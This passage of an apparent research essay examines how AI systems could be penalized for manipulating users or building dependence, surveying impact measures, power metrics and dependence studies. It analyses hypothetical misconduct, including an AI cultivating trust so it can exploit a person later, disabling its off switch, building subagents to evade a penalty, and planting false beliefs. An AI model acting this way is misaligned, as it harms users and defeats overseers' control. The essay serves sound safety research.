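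Anthropic wants Claude's confidence to follow evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. This avoids penalizing a true belief that experts have yet to accept, but it makes Claude the judge of what is true. Anthropic concedes that the line between manipulation and respectful influence can be ethically complicated, and asks Claude to draw it using its understanding of human ethics. Anthropic calls it a "red flag for manipulation" if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is trying to influence them, or expects that they would be upset to find out.

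The test distinguishes well between teaching someone and building up a reserve of their trust. A tutor can tell a pupil, "I'm explaining this so that you understand compound interest," but a system building a reserve could hardly tell someone that it was giving good advice so that they would follow bad advice later. However, the test relies on the system applying it to itself honestly, and a system with such a plan has a strong incentive not to.

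Anthropic's rules on dependence are closer still to the problem of the reserve. Claude should encourage independent thinking over reliance on itself, but Anthropic accepts that people can reasonably rely on an AI without checking everything, as they do with a good doctor or an encyclopedia, as long as their trust responds to how reliable the source is. In the example above, the person's trust meets this condition for the first nineteen recommendations. Once they stop checking, their trust would no longer fall if the advice got worse, unless they found out some other way.

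OpenAI's rules have changed more. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first version of its rules for model behaviour, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". Read literally, this discourages a tutor from correcting a mistake. A revised version emphasized "avoiding steering users with an agenda", as part of a broader aim of helping people make their own best decisions. The revision suits teaching much better, because a tutor can correct a pupil's arithmetic without having an agenda. It also focuses on the system's aim, which is what distinguishes the lesson from the reserve. The 27 October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes maximizing users' autonomy, as far as is safe and feasible, among its general principles.

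Both companies' documents set rules of conduct, not numerical penalties proportional to how far a person's beliefs have moved. A system that follows a rule against manipulation does not manipulate people even when it would gain a great deal, whereas a system facing a penalty will do so whenever the gain exceeds the penalty. However, a model may fail to follow a rule. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* says that the constitution directly shapes Claude's behaviour through training, but that Claude's answers may not always live up to it.

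Outsiders have tried to measure how well models follow such rules. *SpecEval* (2025) turned developers' written rules into 2,360 test prompts and used language models to judge the answers of 16 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored an average of 84% on Anthropic's rules. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79%, but scored lower on some important rules, including the one on avoiding political manipulation. These models are now old, so the scores are less informative than the method, which shows that compliance with a written rule can be scored. But a judge that sees one answer to one prompt is in the same position as the classifier reading a single good recommendation.

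### Comparing AI influence with deliberation

Designers could compare the AI's overall influence with that of a process people already trust, so that they don't have to judge individual messages or agree in advance on the correct answer. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens state their views, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the subject in small groups, question experts who disagree, and then state their views again. If an AI moves people in the same direction as such a poll, Hewitt and colleagues take this as some evidence that its influence is good.

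The study used four American polls from between 2019 and 2023, covering 65 proposals on subjects such as taxes, energy and chatbot behaviour. It randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters were asked to discuss one of the poll topics with the model, and the rest, the control group, talked about travel. Conversations on the poll topics lasted ten minutes on average.

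Across the proposals, the average changes in opinion after these conversations were positively associated with the changes in the polls, both for questions about American politics (p = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (p = 0.01). There was no sign of an association in the control group. The six models influenced people in much the same way, although participants liked some far more than others.

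However, the AI conversations did not bring people closer together. In the polls on American politics, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points on a 0–10 scale, but after the AI conversations it was practically unchanged (+0.03). The spread of opinions grew slightly, though not significantly more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this.

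A penalty could use the polls as its baseline. If deliberation raised average support for a proposal from 6.0 to 6.8, an AI that raised it to 6.8 would receive no penalty, while one that left it at 6.0 would be penalised for the missing 0.8. The penalty would then discourage silence, which such penalties usually favour. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt warn in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that a model rewarded instead for keeping people's views the same might prevent them from changing their minds even when they want to.

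But they do not want developers to train models to match the polls. An AI could move people in the right direction with faulty arguments or a one-sided account. It could also have a better influence than the poll, by supplying a fact that the participants never heard, and be penalised for it. The experts who write the briefing materials now make the judgement about what is fair, and Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that no such selection is free of bias. Polls also go out of date, and nobody will hold one on whether a particular person should leave their job.

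The comparison could still expose some self-serving influence. Half of the topics concern chatbots, and one proposal is that chatbots should use a person's past conversations without telling them. If talking to a company's model made people much more favourable to this proposal than deliberation did, that would be a reason to investigate. Hewitt and colleagues consider differences that benefit the company behind the model especially worrying.

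None of these tests follows people long enough to reveal a reserve of trust. *DeliberationBench* compares views before and after one conversation, and the one-month follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues measured political opinions, not trust in the AI. A study lasting several months could test Anthropic's condition that trust should respond to reliability. In a game with small stakes, researchers could make an adviser's advice worse without telling participants, then record how long participants took to start checking it again.

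## Can the penalty count the AI's own gain instead of the person's change?

A lesson on compound interest may change a person as much as a year of being encouraged to rely on an AI system, but only the reliance gives the system much that it can use. Designers could therefore penalize the system for increases in its own ability to achieve things, rather than for how much the person changes. The equal-charge argument assumes that the penalty measures beliefs or their effects, which this one would not.

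### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a penalty of this kind, which they call attainable utility preservation. Designers give the agent a list of auxiliary goals alongside its task. The agent never pursues these goals and nobody has to want them, because they serve only as a gauge of what the agent could do. For each goal $i$, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the agent could collect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty adds up how far these values differ from what they would be if the agent did nothing ($\varnothing$):

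$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|.$$

The agent's reward at each step is then

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)},$$

where $R$ is the task reward and $\lambda$ is a weight that does the same job as $\mu$. The division turns the penalty into a proportion of what the agent could already achieve.

The method relies on abilities overlapping. An agent that breaks a factory's machinery becomes worse at almost every goal involving the factory, including the one its designers should have given it. In one small test world, five randomly generated goals were enough to stop an agent from causing a side effect that none of them described. (The method that Overman and Bayati use to adjust a penalty's weight is a development of this one, with overseers' scores in place of attainable utilities.)

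Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested the penalty in SafeLife, a game where cells on a large grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent had to build or remove certain patterns, and disturbing the green patterns already there did not affect its task reward. The penalty used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network had derived from random exploration. On a building task where new cells kept appearing at random, the penalized agent earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward and caused 39% as many side effects. The results on other tasks were weaker. On one, the penalized agent still caused three quarters as many side effects as the ordinary agent, and on another it caused 63% as many and earned less reward.

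They also varied the weight on the easiest building task.

| Final weight | Side-effect score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.25 | 31.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.19 | 30.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 12.1 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

At the highest penalty weight, the agent stopped moving. A weight of 0.1 roughly halved the side effects with almost no loss in performance, so the penalty was usable at that weight, at least in an environment without people.

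### Applying it to the lesson and the reserve

Suppose, with invented values, that the system's attainable utility is 5 for each auxiliary goal. The lesson raises it to 5.2, because someone who understands interest can act on slightly more of the system's suggestions. If the person comes to depend on the system and would do most things it asked, the utility is 9. The penalty is $0.2\lambda/5 = 0.04\lambda$ for the lesson and $4\lambda/5 = 0.8\lambda$ for creating the dependent follower in one step. Deterring a reserve worth $g$ requires $\lambda$ above $1.25g$, so the reward for a lesson has to exceed only about $0.05g$. In the 24-month example, it had to exceed $1.84g$.

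Going slowly would reduce the system's penalty only a little. If the reserve grows by a small amount each day, the divisor grows with it, and the total penalty is $\lambda\ln(9/5) \approx 0.59\lambda$ instead of $0.8\lambda$. The lesson then needs about $0.07g$. However, each day's change is only about 0.01 units, so the system's estimates must be accurate enough to detect it.

The penalty counts the reserve before activation because each $Q_i$ assumes that the system will do its best at goal $i$ from now on. If goal $i$ requires money, the best plan in month 12 may be to ask the follower for their savings the next morning. The system's attainable utility therefore rises as soon as the follower becomes willing to hand the money over, even if the system waits until month 18 to ask, so designers don't need to forecast that far ahead.

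They do need the system's model to predict how the person would respond to requests the system has never made. The model has to reflect, for example, that this person would have read the terms of an investment in January but would no longer do so in December. A follower must also be able to help with at least some of the auxiliary goals. If they all concern the arrangement of text on a screen, gaining a follower doesn't affect the system's ability to achieve them.

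A system that planned to exploit the person would need the same prediction. If it used one model for both planning and the penalty, it would foresee the penalty whenever it foresaw the benefit of gaining a follower. But the SafeLife agent estimated its attainable utility with a separate network that stayed fixed while the agent trained. An agent built this way could learn to use a person's trust while the network still estimated its utility as if the person were a stranger.

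Turner and colleagues describe another weakness. In one of their test worlds, the designers will switch the agent off unless it disables the switch within two steps. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250 points, and doing nothing is worth 249 because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is the difference, so the agent avoids shutdown with a penalty of 1. Turner and colleagues fix this with an inaction rollout, the simulated wait described earlier. The penalty then compares a future where the agent disabled the switch and is still running with one where it did nothing and was switched off.

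The same problem affects the reserve. If a system could make someone dependent on it within a year, its attainable utility already includes part of the value of doing so. With a daily discount factor of 0.999, a follower who will add 4 units after 365 days of cultivation is worth about 2.8 units on the first day, so the cultivation adds only 1.2. A more persuasive system that needed 30 days would add about 0.12. The simulated wait doesn't solve this, because it lasts only a few steps and the system could still win the person over afterwards. The penalty for the lesson shrinks too, since the system could give it on any day, so designers could raise $\lambda$. But a value of $\lambda$ chosen for the slower system would be about ten times too low for the faster one.

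### Penalizing gains but not losses

Turner and colleagues' penalty uses the absolute change in attainable utility, so it also penalizes a system for becoming less able to achieve things. This is a serious problem for teaching that makes people more independent. Suppose a system with an attainable utility of 9 teaches someone who depends on it to check its recommendations. If its attainable utility falls to 6, the penalty is $3\lambda/9 \approx 0.33\lambda$, about eight times the penalty for the lesson on compound interest, so the system would do better to leave the person dependent.

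Penalizing only losses would be worse. An agent that disables its off switch gains attainable utility compared with being switched off, so it would receive no penalty. In the researchers' five small test worlds, the full penalty with simulated waiting passed every test, but a version that penalized only losses let the agent disable the switch.

Turner later proposed penalizing only gains. This variant also replaces the auxiliary goals with the agent's own task, because an agent might otherwise find ways to become much better at its task without becoming better at anything on the list. If $V$ is how much task reward the agent could still collect, the penalty is proportional to

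$$\max\left(0,\; V_{\text{after acting}} - V_{\text{after doing nothing}}\right).$$

The new penalty exempts reward that the agent earns immediately. It usually wouldn't apply to teaching someone to check the system's advice, but it would still apply to resisting shutdown. In the off-switch world, a simple agent with the original penalty resisted shutdown at any weight up to 1, but with the new penalty it resisted only at weights up to 0.125.

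Penalizing the AI's own gain would still discourage a tutor from preparing students for later lessons. If its task is to raise test scores, the tutor would not be penalized for raising today's score. But a lesson on percentages also makes next month's lesson on compound interest more productive, and the penalty would apply to that increase in what the tutor could still achieve. One critic also objected that a penalty on the agent's gains can't prevent side effects, even in principle. An agent gains nothing by breaking a vase, so it would not be penalized for it. A system that left someone confused about money would not be penalized either, unless the confusion was useful to it.

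### When someone else holds the power

Armstrong objects in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) that an agent can avoid the penalty by moving power into other agents. In his example, a robot earns a reward when any robot reaches a blue button, and its penalty depends on how quickly it could reach a red one. The short route to the blue button passes close to the red one, so the robot builds a second robot and sends that instead. The first robot stays where it is, no nearer to the red button, and incurs no penalty. Designers could try to add the second robot's abilities to the penalty, but they would first have to define which things count as agents in a way that excludes, for example, a boulder that rolls down the corridor and presses the button.

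The trick works only if the first robot gives up some control. If the second robot would obey a shout of "go south!", the first could get the red button pressed by shouting, so its attainable utility would rise. So whether loyal people are a loophole depends on what they would do when asked. The table uses invented values for a system with 30 auxiliary goals, each with an attainable utility of 5.

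| Person | Effect on the 30 goals | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A pupil who has had the lesson | Each rises by 0.2 | $0.04\lambda$ |
| A follower who does whatever the system asks | Each rises by 4 | $0.8\lambda$ |
| A follower who obeys only on one subject | One rises by 4 | $0.027\lambda$ |
| A convert who pursues the system's aim unprompted and ignores its other requests | No change | 0 |

The penalty works well against general obedience but poorly against narrow loyalty, which it penalises less than an ordinary lesson. It doesn't count the convert at all. The values favour the objection, because auxiliary goals often share resources. A follower who would hand over their savings helps with nearly every goal that takes money, while someone loyal only in how they vote may help with very few.

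Turner's own-task variant would register both the narrow follower and the convert, because both make the system's actual aim easier to achieve. Armstrong replies that an agent can restrict what it will be able to do later. In one version, the first robot programs the second to do nothing until it sees that the first is not trying its hardest at the measured goal, and then to act freely within certain restrictions. The first robot's attainable utility stays the same because the calculation assumes that it tries its hardest. Getting a person to follow such an instruction precisely would be difficult, but the system doesn't have to cancel the whole penalty. Telling people to ignore its advice outside one subject might reduce the penalty considerably.

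Armstrong also finds that a penalty on gains favours helpers the agent does not control, while a penalty on losses favours helpers it does control. Removing the penalty on losses to avoid penalising teaching would therefore leave a system freer to create converts. Keeping both penalties wouldn't solve the problem. Armstrong compares the agent to someone who carries very little cash but keeps a bank card.

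### Rewarding the person's power

Designers could measure the person's power instead and reward the system for increasing it. Harms's measure asks how much better things turn out for someone when their own values determine what they ask for than when randomly chosen values do:

$$\text{power} = \mathbb{E}\left[v \mid \text{own order}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[v \mid \text{random person's order}\right],$$

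where $v$ is the value of the outcome by the person's own standards. His example is the queen who scores broccoli at −50, cake at +10 and pizza at +80. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the other foods 5% of the time. Her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other foods 15% of the time. She therefore gets pizza with probability 0.645 and each of the others with probability 0.1775, for an expected score of

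$$0.645 \times 80 + 0.1775 \times (10 - 50) = 44.5.$$

If a random person's tastes determined the order, each food would be equally likely and the queen's expected score would be 13.3. Her power is the difference, about 31. If her servants always brought what she ordered, her power would be between 56 and 57.

Suppose instead that the servants ignore her orders, read her body language and always bring pizza. She gets the best possible dinner, but her power is zero. Harms gets this result by assuming, in both halves of the formula, that her body language expresses a random person's tastes, so only her order can make a difference.

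Teaching can raise this measure. If a lesson stopped the queen from ordering the wrong dish by mistake, her power with the unreliable servants would rise from 31.2 to 36.7. If she came to follow an adviser's choice of dish 80% of the time, regardless of her own tastes, it would fall to 6.2, even if the adviser always named pizza. A measure based only on the size of a change could not count a lesson and a loss of independence in opposite directions, as this one does here.

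The measure is less helpful while the adviser is still behaving well. For the first 17 months of the reserve case, the adviser asks the person what they want and gives advice that suits their aims. The person's choices then reflect their values better, so the person's power appears to grow.

It also doesn't protect the person's values. Harms averages power over a fixed list of possible values, in which simple ones count for more. If he had used the values people are likely to have, a system could sometimes have increased their power by making those values more random. But because the list is fixed, making the queen love broccoli leaves her power unchanged. The system would still have a reason to change her tastes if the new ones made her give clearer orders, so Harms multiplied power by his similarity factor.

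He withdrew the formula because of a flaw in its second half, where the order and the body language belong to the same random person. In the first half, they usually conflict. A sufficiently powerful AI could make the difference between the two halves as large as possible by obeying when the order and the body language conflict and bringing about something almost everyone hates when they agree. Real people's orders nearly always agree with their wishes, so they would get the terrible outcome.

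### Power over the long term

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, avoid the subtraction. They count how many goals a person could achieve and how reliably:

$$W = \log_2 \sum_g V_g^2.$$

$V_g$ is the probability that the person would achieve goal $g$ if they wanted it. Squaring it gives more weight to goals the person can achieve reliably. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has a power of 1, while someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has a power of 0. The AI's only task is to increase people's power now and in the future, with extra weight on those who have little. It doesn't guess what anyone actually wants.

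Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small gridworld with one simulated human behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the AI learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, although its reward had no term for doors. They did not test whether such a system would also teach people useful skills, but they say their intuition is that it would. This is plausible, because their model includes how reliably a person chooses good actions, and improving that reliability raises $V_g$.

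In an invented example, someone has two possible savings goals and a 60% chance of achieving whichever one they choose. A lesson raises that chance to 90% and $W$ from −0.47 to 0.70. If they leave everything to the AI instead, the chance is 95% and $W$ is 0.85, so dependence scores higher than the lesson on the basic measure.

As a remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume that it might at some point start acting at random, or even minimizing people's power. Suppose the dependent person's chance of success falls to 10% if that happens, while the person who had the lesson still succeeds 90% of the time. Teaching is then better whenever the assumed chance of such a failure by the AI is above about 6%. This is a promising way to deal with the reserve, because it counts the harm of depending on a system that turns against the person, without anyone having to detect that the system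 plans to do so. Designers would still need to estimate how well people would cope without the system.

The objective could also encourage influence that most people would object to. Heitzig and Potham expect that the AI might give people false beliefs about how others will behave if this helped everyone achieve more. They suggest penalizing the gap between what people expect of others and what the AI expects. The AI might also disable a button that would destroy it, since it couldn't help anyone once destroyed. If it considered itself helpful enough, it might disable a pause button too. Like Harms's measure, their objective covers possible goals and gives the AI no reason to leave a person's actual goals alone.

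### Dependence in real conversations

The best available evidence on whether assistants reduce people's power in practice is Sharma and colleagues' study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, cited earlier as evidence of deference. An automated tool rated each conversation for three risks: that the AI might distort the user's picture of reality, that the user might hand over a moral judgement, and that the user might hand over a decision that depends on their values. Severe risk was rare, and the most common kind was distorted beliefs. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and vulnerability tended to go with higher risk. Risk was also more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health.

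In a separate analysis of user-rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, moderate or severe risk became more common over time, especially after May 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe risk, so developers who train on such ratings could unintentionally reward a system for building dependence.

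One group of users came close to the reserve case. They asked the assistant what to say to a romantic partner, sent its words with little or no change, and came back for the next message, sometimes more than 100 times in one conversation. According to the tool's summary, they did this "without developing independent communication capacity". Some people who had sent AI-written messages later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

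These rates don't separate reliance from learning. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they couldn't check how well anyone wrote or decided before using the assistant or after stopping. They mostly measured the potential for harm, because they could rarely tell from a transcript what someone went on to do. They also counted a lost skill only if the person needed it to see the world accurately or act on their values, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation does not count as disempowered. By that standard, a person who had stopped checking good financial advice might not count either until the advice turned bad. The four-week misinformation study described earlier separated reliance from learning better, because it tested people both with and without the chatbot's help.
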